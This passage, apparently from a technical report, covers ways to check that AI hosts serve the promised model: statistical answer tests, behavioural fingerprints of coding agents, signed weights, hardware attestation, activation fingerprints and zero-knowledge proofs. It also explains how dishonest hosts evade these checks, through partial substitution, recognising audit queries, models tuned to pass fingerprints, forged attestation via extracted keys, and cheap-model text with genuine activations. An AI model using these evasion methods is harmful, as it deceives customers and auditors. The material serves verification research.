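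For each question, a *chi-squared test* compares the two sets of counts. Suppose the official model picks A 600 times in 1,000, and the reseller's picks it 20 times in 50. If they were the same model, the combined share of A would be 620/1,050, so the validator would expect about 29.5 As from the reseller. The statistic adds up the squared differences between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

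$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{actual}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}\approx 7.9$$

The p-value is about 0.005. Now suppose that the other four questions show nothing and each has a p-value of 0.5. A plain average of the five would be 0.4, which would bury the one strong result. The *Cauchy combination test* avoids this by converting each p-value $p_j$ into a number that becomes very large when $p_j$ is small, and averaging those numbers:

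$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\big[\pi(0.5-p_j)\big]\approx 12.7,\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}\approx 0.025$$

The reseller fails at the 5% level. This is useful when a cheating reseller recognises some of the questions and sends them to the genuine model, since one question it fails to recognise can be enough to catch it.

Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of promised and served model among 16 models, so 15 of every 16 cases were substitutions. With 250 requests, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct for the four promised models they studied most closely, but a test that always reported a substitution would score 93.75%. The average p-values are more informative because they separated clearly, at around 0.5 or higher for honest service and mostly between 0.001 and 0.0001 for substitutes. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of up to 96 cents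 to build the reference.

The official API is a reliable reference only if the developer serves the named model there. In Parikh's audit, one of the two unresolved endpoints was Mistral's API for Mistral Small 3.2. Its answers were usually closest to those of a newer Mistral model. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the old name, or a fixed 12-token prefix may have changed the answers.

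Developers can also run checks. Moonshot, for example, has a vendor verifier for companies that host its Kimi models. A developer knows best how its model should behave, but it often competes with the hosts it is judging. A host would therefore want an independent validator to repeat any failed test.

None of this helps when the developer is also the host, because the official API is then the suspect.

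### Substituting only some of the answers

A host can make cheating harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose it picks 10% of requests at random. The chance that 30 responses include at least one from the substitute is

$$1-0.9^{30}\approx 0.96$$

or 96%. But the validator doesn't know which response that is, and nothing about it may look unusual. In the A-or-B example, a host that mixes the two models in this way picks A 58% of the time overall, when the promised model alone would pick it 60% of the time. The 50-question test that caught a full substitution 84% of the time would catch this host only about 6% of the time, barely more than its 3% false positive rate.

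More questions would help, but the number rises quickly. At a 5% false positive rate, a validator needs about 37 questions to have an 80% chance of catching the full substitution, and about 3,700 for the 10% version. The difference between the service and the promised model is ten times smaller, and the number of answers needed grows with the square of that. The MMD shrinks in the same way. If $\rho$ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, then

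$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,(1-\rho)P+\rho Q\big)=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)$$

so a 10% mixture has 1% of the discrepancy of a full swap.

Miao and colleagues' method can estimate $\rho$ if the validator has reference answers from the likely substitutes. If the promised model picks A 60% of the time, the substitute 40% and the service 55%, the best estimate is that a quarter of the requests went to the substitute. But they tested the method only in simulations, and it would give the same estimate for an honest host whose system prompt lowered the rate from 60% to 55%.

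### Separating honest settings from odd answers

A validator may miss a 10% substitution if it widens its tolerance to allow for honest hosts' settings, such as temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish settings from substitution on the grounds that a setting tends to shift all the answers a little, while a substitute produces a few answers that the promised model would be unlikely to write.

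The validator needs the promised model's weights, but only text from the host. It runs each returned answer through its own copy, which gives the probability of every token in turn. A token's *surprisal* is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

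where $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is the average surprisal the model would expect there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. A score near zero means that the answer is about as surprising as the model's own answers usually are.

Suppose an answer has four tokens, each "yes" or "no", and the promised model gives "yes" a probability of 90% every time. The surprisal is 0.105 for "yes" and 2.303 for "no", with an average of 0.325 and a variance of 0.434. An answer with one "no" has a score of 1.0, which is unremarkable. An answer with three has a score of 4.3, and the promised model would produce three or more only about 0.4% of the time.

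The test then has three steps:

1. Find the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up to as close to zero as possible. This cancels much of the shift caused by the host's settings.
2. At that temperature, count the answers that score above 3.
3. Compare the count with a limit. To set it, the validator simulates honest audits under each of 16 to 19 permitted configurations, finds the count that only 5% of audits exceed in each, and uses the highest.

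*API-TAIL* reports results for two promised models and several substitutes. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed a host that used a substitute for 10% of its answers. "Short" means answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and "ordinary" means answers of up to 400 tokens with the host's default settings.

| Promised model | Substitute | Short | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
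| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

*API-TAIL* adjusted model equality testing to accept the same permitted configurations and found that it caught none of the 10% substitutions tested. The new test is a clear improvement, but it has a serious gap. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served by its developer with default settings, the new test missed it every time. Doubling the requests to 400 made no difference, and raising the substitution rate to 25% increased the power only to 7%. A host could plausibly make this substitution to save money or avoid an upgrade.

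The false positive rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints whose hosts appeared honest. The company had excluded another ten that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompts or ignored the requested temperature. A validator checking such a host would need the contract to specify whether those choices were allowed. An audit of 200 requests cost under 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip.

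*Ventor-QTest* (2026), a test of companies that host DeepSeek models, likewise takes its probabilities only from the trusted reference. It distinguishes persistent differences from intermittent ones, which matters if a host substitutes only when it is busy.

### Coding agents

Many customers now use language models through a *coding agent*, which reads files, edits code and runs commands on the customer's machine. The software around the model, called a *harness*, adds its own instructions and feeds the results of each command back to the model. A fingerprint built from direct questions and answers may not work when the model is used through a coding agent, because the harness affects what the model writes.

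Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, look at what the agent does instead. In their method, LIDAR, the validator gives the agent three pairs of small programming tasks. The first pair shows whether it checks its work after an edit, the second how it recovers from a temporary failure, and the third what it does when the written specification contradicts the tests. The two tasks in a pair have the same goal but differ in one detail, such as an instruction, so the validator can also see how the agent adapts. The validator then compares the agent's actions on all six tasks with records from known models.

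In tests with 24 models and three harnesses, LIDAR identified the right model between 91.4% and 98.9% of the time. When the tests also included unfamiliar models from the same families, balanced accuracy fell to about 80%. A host could easily be using a model that the validator has never enrolled, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to accuracy in practice.

The commands run on a machine that the validator controls, so a dishonest host can't falsify the record of which files the agent opened or whether it ran the tests. The host can still influence the agent by adding hidden instructions. The validator needs separate reference records for each harness, because the same model behaves differently in each.

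### Counting secret words in a summary

These tests all look for natural differences between models, whereas SUMMARK adds one on purpose. The validator's adapter makes each model $m$ favour a secret set of tokens, $G_m$, in its reasoning summaries. The sets are about the same size, and Zhang and colleagues limit how much any two overlap so that a summary marked for one model doesn't also pass as another's.

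To check a summary $s$ of $T$ tokens, the validator counts how many are in the set for the promised model. It then standardises the count $C_m(s)$:

$$Z_m(s)=\frac{C_m(s)-\mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)}$$

Here $\mu_m(T)$ and $\sigma_m(T)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the count, which the validator estimated at enrolment from other summaries by that model. Suppose genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 40 secret tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with 38 scores −0.4 and one with 25 scores −3. With a pass mark of −2.33, which fails 1% of genuine summaries if the scores are normally distributed, the first passes and the second fails.

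Short summaries give weaker evidence. In a 25-token summary, the average number of secret tokens would be 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A substitute that used secret tokens at the same rate as before would include about six and pass with a score of −1.6. The validator can also calculate the score for every enrolled model. The one with the highest score is probably the one the host was using.

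Zhang and colleagues report that SUMMARK reliably detects a model of a different family or size at low false positive rates, with little effect on answer quality. They define a model's identity only by its family and size, so an 8-bit or 4-bit copy counts as the same model. They treat changes of precision as a separate diagnostic problem. The signal survives light editing better than it survives a complete rewrite by another language model. The experiment described earlier showed that the signal can also be forged.

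The most important limit is that a genuine summary does not certify the answer. The validator sees neither the customer's question nor the answer, so it couldn't notice if the summary described reasoning unrelated to the answer.

### Models tuned to pass

A host can also train a weaker model to pass a fingerprint test it knows about. Zhang, Li and Wang showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (June 2026) that this can be cheap, and that the weaker model can still do ordinary tasks well enough that customers don't notice.

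A host only has to imitate the model on the questions a validator asks, which are limited in number and usually of a kind the validator has described in public. Bruckner argued that imitating a model's answers to arbitrary questions would amount to running the model, which is probably right if the questions really are arbitrary.

A pass on a published test is therefore weaker evidence than the error rates suggest, because researchers measured most of those rates on models that nobody had tuned to deceive them. A failure is still informative. Validators can make imitation harder by varying the type of question as well as the wording, and by including tasks that the weaker model can't do. Parikh suggests keeping some questions in reserve, but has not tested whether this works.

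### Why log-probabilities are hard to get

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if hosts returned log-probabilities. If a model says "yes" 70% of the time, a validator needs about 8,000 answers to estimate that rate from text alone to within one percentage point. A log-probability gives the same figure in one request, apart from small rounding differences. Cai and colleagues conclude that where log-probabilities are available, checks based on them offer stronger guarantees than text-only tests.

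Log-probabilities are often unavailable to customers. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic, Mistral and AWS Bedrock returned none. The restrictions that followed the extraction attacks protected developers from one kind of theft, but they also removed evidence that customers could use to check a model.

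The trade-off depends on what the host returns. Those attacks needed logit bias to get log-probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A host that returned only the log-probability of each sampled token, and didn't allow logit bias, would reveal much less about the final layer while still giving a validator far more information than text alone. Developers may object that these log-probabilities also make slightly better training data for distillation, though people can already distill models without them.

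Log-probabilities don't stop a host from cheating selectively, because a host that recognises an audit can get both the answer and the log-probabilities from the genuine model. *API-TAIL* shows that a validator with the weights can calculate the probabilities itself instead of relying on the host's figures. For a closed model, the developer would have to calculate them for the validator or give the validator an account with fuller access than ordinary customers have. The developer could limit that account's queries to make extraction harder, but the host should not be able to tell which requests to its own service come from the same validator.

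## Signed weights and attested hardware

In the tests described so far, the validator infers which model is running from its answers. A more direct approach is to check the weights file, and then the machine that loads it.

### Signing the file

A published hash does not reveal tampering if an attacker can replace the hash as well as the weights. A *digital signature* solves this problem. The developer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key, then hashes the weights and signs the hash with the private key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key could have made the signature.

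A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine the current weights with an outdated configuration and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends signing one *manifest* that lists the hash of every file. The developer should sign as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter the model before publication. The host should check the signature when it downloads the files and again just before loading them.

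In 2025 Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a free library for signing models. By default it uses Sigstore, a set of tools that ties each signature to an online identity the developer already has, so the developer has no long-lived private key that could be stolen. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where a host and a validator can both look up a model's entry and confirm that the developer sent them the same file. The log doesn't have to reveal the weights, because the signature covers only their hash. According to the Coalition, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

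A valid signature proves that whoever controls the signing identity signed these exact bytes. The Coalition notes that a signature does not guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can also sign a statement about the model, such as its score on a safety test, but the signature only shows who made the statement. Signing doesn't help much against theft either, because the signature is separate from the weights. A thief can discard it and sign the stolen copy under another name.

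For a hosted model, a signature has the same weakness as a published hash. It covers a file in storage, but the host can run a different model to answer customers.

### Checking the weights as they load

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check closer to the running model. Ordinary signing software reads the whole file in order on the computer's main processor (CPU). Gan and Ghodsi found this took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes. Some systems also load weights directly from storage onto the graphics chip (GPU), bypassing the CPU check.

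Sentry does the hashing on the GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. With four blocks, the GPU computes four hashes, combines them into two, and combines those into one. Changing any weight changes its block's hash and therefore the final one.

The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the type of hash. The biggest gain, 269-fold, was for GPT2-XL and would cut 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. Hashing that 8.6-gigabyte model needed 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory. Signing a single hash took about 9 milliseconds. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, so the results provide little evidence about models spread across many GPUs.

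A host could feasibly run such a check every time it loads a model, which would protect an honest host from an intruder or a compromised download site. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that the party running Sentry is secure, and a dishonest host could skip the check, or pass it and then load something else. They suggest that protected hardware could relax this assumption.

### How attestation works

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the computer's operator cannot read or alter through software. The most relevant kind here is the *confidential virtual machine*, in which the processor encrypts the memory of one virtual computer with keys that the rest of the system never gets. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the purpose as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls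 the data.

Protecting the CPU alone is not enough, because language models run mostly on GPUs. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes Slalom, a 2019 system that sent the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. Slalom disguised the customer's input, but the GPU still received the weights in readable form. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts its link to the CPU.

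The hardware can also produce an *attestation report*, a signed statement of what software it has loaded. Suppose the small company with the chest X-ray model wants a cloud company to run it without being able to copy it. They could proceed as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host, but keeps the decryption key.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor *measures* the software by computing a hash of it as it loads.
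3. The software creates a new pair of keys inside the protected memory. The processor puts the measurement, the new public key and a random number from the validator into a report, and signs it with a key tied to that chip. The random number stops the host from reusing an old report.
4. The validator checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, using certificates from the chip maker. It then compares the measurement with the approved value. The GPU produces its own report. Intel's attestation service can check the two together by forwarding the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.
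5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the decryption key so that only this virtual machine can read it, and sends it. This is *conditional key release*.
6. The software decrypts the weights, hashes them, and stops if the hash differs from the registered one.
7. A hospital's software opens an encrypted connection and checks that the connection's public key is the one in the report. The X-ray therefore goes to the measured software, and the host's other machines only pass along data they cannot read.

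This protects both the developer and the customer. The host runs the weights but cannot read them, so its employees have no readable file to leak. The hospital learns which software and weights produce its results and keeps its scans private.

### What the report has to include

The measurement in step 2 usually covers the software present when the virtual machine starts. The host may load the weights later from a separate file, so a genuine report may not identify which model is running. If the approved software will load any weights it is given, the host could supply a 4-bit copy without changing the measurement. Step 6 prevents this only if the software performs the check and the hospital can see the expected hash.

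*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and uses that hash in all later attestations. These attestations also cover the system prompt, because the validator's statistical tests often cannot distinguish a change of prompt from a change of model. *KNOX* (2026) applies the same approach to individual answers, hashing each request's input and output and linking them to the hash of the weights and the GPU's report.

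A quantised copy of a model needs its own approved hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which the protected environment quantises the model and publishes a report linking the copy's hash to the original's. The validator can then accept the new hash without seeing either file.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that a measurement identifies a program without showing what the program does. If the serving software is open source and always compiles to the same file, a validator can read the code and calculate the expected measurement itself. If the code is secret, the validator has to trust whoever supplied the expected value. The software could secretly send some requests to another model, and every report would still match the expected value.

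Imamura proposes auditing secret code inside a trusted execution environment. One protected program compiles the code and certifies which source produced the compiled program. Another runs automated checks on the same source and certifies the results. The validator matches the hashes in the two certificates with the measurement of the running service. In Imamura's demonstration, a security scanner checked a Python script this way.

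The same method can apply to weights. In *Attestable Audits*, a protected environment tests the model and publishes a report that links the model's hash to its score. This would reduce the risk of theft that comes with giving the validator a copy of the model. But Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. The validator should therefore choose the tests in advance, as it should when testing a host through the API.

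### What the protection costs

Encryption usually slows the machine down only a little. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs that found an overhead below 7% for most language-model queries, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the overhead came from moving encrypted data between the CPU and the GPU.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the newer B200's performance on the same work and the same machine with confidential computing on and off.

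| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with software adapted to the protected mode | under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Standard serving software, poorly configured | 30–40% |

With a 3% loss, a host that needed 100 machines would need about 103. With a 35% loss, it would need about 154.

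The difference comes mainly from how the CPU sends instructions to the GPU. Each instruction took 3.45 microseconds to send without protection and 15.7 with it, because the protected GPU receives instructions over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid simulated a model that needs about 181 instructions to write each token. Sending them one at a time took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When all the instructions were bundled together, protection added 4% to the time.

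Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they say Nvidia reports similar results. They did not measure attestation or how long a confidential machine takes to start, and they did not test whether the protection is secure. Startup time may matter to a host that keeps switching models on the same GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which swapping models was faster without the protection.

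### Who offers it

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a large working example. Zhou and colleagues describe it as combining hardware attestation, stateless processing and published software images. *Stateless* means that a server keeps nothing from a request after answering it. Publishing the software lets outside researchers examine the programs that the measurements refer to, so users do not have to rely only on Apple's description. Because Apple runs the service, users still have to trust Apple's hardware and physical security.

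Customers of the best-known language models mostly cannot get this kind of evidence. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, Google rents out confidential virtual machines but does not offer protected execution through its Vertex AI model service. Amazon does not offer its related product, Nitro Enclaves, through Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI document no such option. *Beyond Training* argues that companies could comply if a regulator gave them two or three years to offer protected execution, because the hardware is already in production and they would mainly have to connect it to their model services.

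### When the host owns the building

Attestation is meant to protect a model from the people who run the machine, but those people may have physical access to it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to prove that their attestation reports are genuine. They needed physical access to a server, control of its operating system, and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The processors were fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status.

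With an extracted key, the researchers could sign a report stating that any computer was running any software. They also used a report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU programs without protection. SecurityWeek quotes their explanation that Nvidia's scheme relies on the confidential virtual machine, so breaking the CPU's attestation also breaks the GPU's. They also extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

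A host with one compromised processor could therefore defeat the whole procedure for the X-ray model. It could forge a report for the approved software, receive the developer's decryption key and copy the weights. It could then send forged reports to hospitals while answering with a cheaper model. Neither the developer nor the hospitals could detect the forgery from the reports alone.

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the position the company took on WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published shortly before that worked on an older type of memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the problem in existing processors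 with a software update, so the weakness will probably last as long as the hardware does.

AMD's response to an attack usually depends on whether the attack requires physical access. AMD declined to fix another attack that needed access to the motherboard, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. It did release fixes for a flaw that a host could exploit through software alone, described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. However, in December 2025 it also began releasing fixes for an attack that required physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered the attack out of scope.

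So the guarantee depends on who has physical access to the machine, which an ordinary attestation report does not show. Phala (2025), whose software was among the *TEE.fail* targets, told customers that its cloud was secure but conceded that "attestation alone doesn't prove where your confidential workloads actually run."

Several proposals would add this information. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines evidence from the chip maker and the data centre's operator. Intel has announced a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places.

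A forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, compares what three cloud companies already provide. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a confidential machine is in its cloud. Google's ordinary confidential machines come without such a statement, so the engineer could run Google's published startup software in a basement and get a report that looked the same. Amazon's Nitro gives a simple signed statement but lacks the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's systems, so customers have to trust Amazon. According to the post, the tools for Intel's scheme had not yet been released.

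These proposals work best when the host rents its machines. If a small company runs the X-ray model in a large cloud company's data centre, it controls the software but cannot enter the building. The cloud company can vouch for the machine's location, and a physical attack would succeed only if the cloud company joined in the fraud. The attack would involve several employees and could ruin the cloud company's reputation if one of them reported it.

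If the host owns the building, no one else confirms its statement about where the machines are. The developer could require the host to put the machines in a data centre run by someone else, or let the validator inspect the site and seal the servers. Otherwise, the developer should assume that a determined host can get the weights. The validator should also keep testing the model's answers, because a host that forges its reports and substitutes a cheaper model still has to pass those tests.

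### Gaps that better locks would not close

A host can set up one properly attested machine and use it only for inspections. A validator that checks the machine's attestation report but sends its requests through the ordinary API cannot tell which machine answers them. Customers can rule out this substitution only if their own software checks the report and encrypts each request to the key in it. Most existing applications would need new software to do this. A reseller could still pass the encrypted requests along, but it could no longer read or rewrite them.

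Validators would still have to trust the chip makers even if nobody could physically attack their hardware. The chip makers certify the keys that sign the reports, and in the combined check Intel's service relies on Nvidia's verdict on the GPU. Outsiders can inspect only part of these systems. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found Nvidia's public information fragmented and incomplete, and only one component, a driver module, was open source. Its researchers had to speculate about how some other parts work. A validator can reduce its dependence on any one manufacturer by comparing services that run on different makers' chips, but it must still rely on some manufacturer.

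Encrypted weights also do nothing to stop extraction through ordinary queries, because the protected machine still has to return readable answers.

Protection can even make distillation harder to detect, because developers rely partly on patterns in the prompts, which neither the developer nor the host can read in this design. The developer could put a classifier inside the measured software and have it report only suspicious accounts. Customers would then need to know what the classifier sends out and to whom, so the validator would have to examine its code as carefully as the code that runs the model.

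## Commitments and proofs for individual responses

Attestation provides evidence about a machine. A host can also provide evidence about a single answer by recording some of the numbers the model computed while generating it. A validator can then check whether the registered weights produce those numbers. If the validator holds the weights, it can use the checks that need the least computing. The strongest checks keep the weights secret but take far more computing than generating the answer did.

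### Rerunning the request

A validator with its own copy of the model can run the customer's prompt and the host's answer through it, as *API-TAIL* does. This is faster than generating the answer, because the validator can process the whole text at once, while the host had to produce it one token at a time. *DiFR* puts the speed-up at three to five times.

The text of one answer is weak evidence of which model produced it, so the host also supplies evidence from the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes, such as the hidden state. An ordinary hash of the activations won't work, because a tiny rounding difference would change the whole hash. Sending the activations themselves takes too much space. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final hidden states for 32 tokens fill 262 kilobytes.

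Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this to 258 bytes:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the host takes the final hidden state and keeps only the 128 largest values and their positions. Rounding mostly disturbs small values, so the large ones come out nearly the same on different chips.
2. The host finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and sends its coefficients with the answer.
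3. The validator runs the text through its own copy and finds the 128 largest values there.
4. It puts their positions into the host's polynomial and compares the results with its own values.

Suppose the host keeps only its two largest values, 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5. The line $y=2x+1$ passes through both, so the host sends the numbers 2 and 1. If the validator's largest values are also at positions 3 and 5, the formula gives 7 and 11, which should match the validator's own values. If they are at positions 4 and 9, the formula gives 9 and 19, which probably won't match. The host doesn't have to send the positions, which would take up two-thirds of the space.

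A computer stores each number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. The validator accepts the answer if at most 38 of the 128 values have the wrong power of two and the fractions of the rest are close enough. Ong and colleagues tested this with several models, two types of graphics chip and three versions of the software for one of the main calculations.

| What the host ran | Values with the wrong power of two, out of 128 |
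|---|---|
| The promised model, on various chips and software | at most 28 |
| The promised model with a hidden system prompt | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The hidden prompts included a short instruction to praise tacos. The method also detected a host that used 16-bit numbers after promising 32-bit ones, and it produced no false positives or false negatives. But Ong and colleagues chose the limit of 38 after studying these error counts, which partly explains the perfect score. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and 8-bit copies are among the substitutes a host is most likely to use.

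Recording and validating the fingerprints takes little time, and storing them takes little space. For a model with 13 billion weights, recording the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation took 81 milliseconds. The fingerprints for a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would fill about 8 gigabytes.

*DiFR* describes a more sensitive fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The host and validator use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix, and each multiplies its hidden state by this matrix to get a short list of numbers. Similar hidden states give similar lists, so the validator only has to measure the distance between the two lists. Activation-DiFR separated 4-bit copies from the genuine model almost perfectly after two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

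### Genuine fingerprints on cheap text

A host can defeat both fingerprints by writing the answer with a cheap model and then running the text through the genuine one to get the activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that a matching fingerprint proves only that someone can reconstruct the activations from the text.

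Judging by the speed figures in *DiFR*, this trick would cost the host less than honest service, although the paper argues that it would cost as much because the host still has to run the genuine model. Suppose the cheap model costs a tenth as much to run as the genuine one, and a single pass of the genuine model over finished text costs between a fifth and a third as much as generating it. The host would then spend 30% to 43% of what honest service would cost.

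A second test from the same paper, Token-DiFR, checks how the host chose each token. A seed determines the sequence of random values used in sampling. Common serving software adds one of these values to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5, and their random values are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the software picks "no". A validator with the same weights and seed gets almost the same totals. If the host returned "yes", the validator records a gap of 0.3. It averages these gaps over many tokens.

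Honest hosts and validators agreed on more than 98% of tokens, so even a small drop in agreement can reveal a substitute model. The test detected 4-bit copies of the model within 300 tokens. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits.

The host sends no extra data for this test, but it has to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it samples. At temperature zero there are no random choices, so a validator with the weights can run the test even on hosts that don't accept a seed. However, a dishonest host could pass this version of the test by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

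To rerun a real customer's request, the validator must see the prompt. *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out that the validator also needs the weights and a good deal of GPU memory. The paper proposes that the host commit to each hidden state, so that a few proofs can replace a full rerun.

### Freivalds' test

Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. To check a claim that $AB=C$, a validator can use a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. It picks a random list of numbers $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Suppose a host reports this product:

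$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 12. If the validator picks $r=(1,1)$, then $Br=(2,4)$ and $A(Br)=(10,22)$, but $Cr=(10,23)$, so it catches the error. If it picks $r=(1,0)$, both sides equal $(4,10)$ and it misses the error. In this example, the test misses the error only when the second entry of $r$ is zero. If the validator draws each entry at random from the integers 0 to 99, the chance of a miss is 1% with one draw of $r$ and 0.01% with two independent draws. For any wrong product, the chance of a miss with one draw is at most 1%.

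Multiplying two matrices with 4,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications. Checking the product with Freivalds' test takes 48 million, because the test only multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers.

To generate one token, a model multiplies each weight matrix $W$ by a single list $x$, so the plain test saves no work. To avoid this, the validator can pick a secret list $r$ at enrolment and compute $rW$ once. When the host later reports that $Wx=y$, the validator compares $(rW)x$ with $ry$, which takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 16 million. The validator no longer needs the weights for this check and could delete them.

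But the host would have to give the validator $x$ and $y$ for every matrix it used. Each pair gives equations in the secret weights, as the lender's answers did in the extraction example, and 4,000 independent pairs would reveal the whole matrix, so the developer would have to trust the validator with the weights anyway. The validator also has to allow for rounding, because the test assumes exact arithmetic, and to recompute the steps that are not matrix products.

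If the weights are secret, the validator needs another kind of proof, because it cannot multiply a commitment to them by $r$, as Lim and Yong (2026) note in *Seal, Then Sample*.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the host show that it calculated an answer correctly without revealing the weights. Suppose an X-ray classifier reduces a picture to two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes a score $w_1a+w_2b$ with the secret weights 2 and −1. For a picture reduced to (3, 1), the host reports a score of 5.

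The host first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, which fixes them. Otherwise it could use any weights that give 5, such as 1 and 2.

It then writes the model as an *arithmetic circuit*, a list of additions and multiplications. Here the list is $t_1=w_1\times 3$, $t_2=w_2\times 1$ and $\text{score}=t_1+t_2$. Real models also have other kinds of steps, which the circuit replaces with lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs.

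To make the *proof*, the host encodes all these values in polynomials, which satisfy a certain equation only if every line of the circuit is correct. The validator checks the equation at one point, picked at random from about $2^{254}$, without seeing the polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the equation holds at the random point, it almost certainly holds everywhere. The commitment stops the host from changing its polynomials after it learns the point, and random numbers mixed into them prevent the validator from working out the weights from the revealed values.

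The validator learns that the committed weights turn (3, 1) into 5, and nothing else about them.

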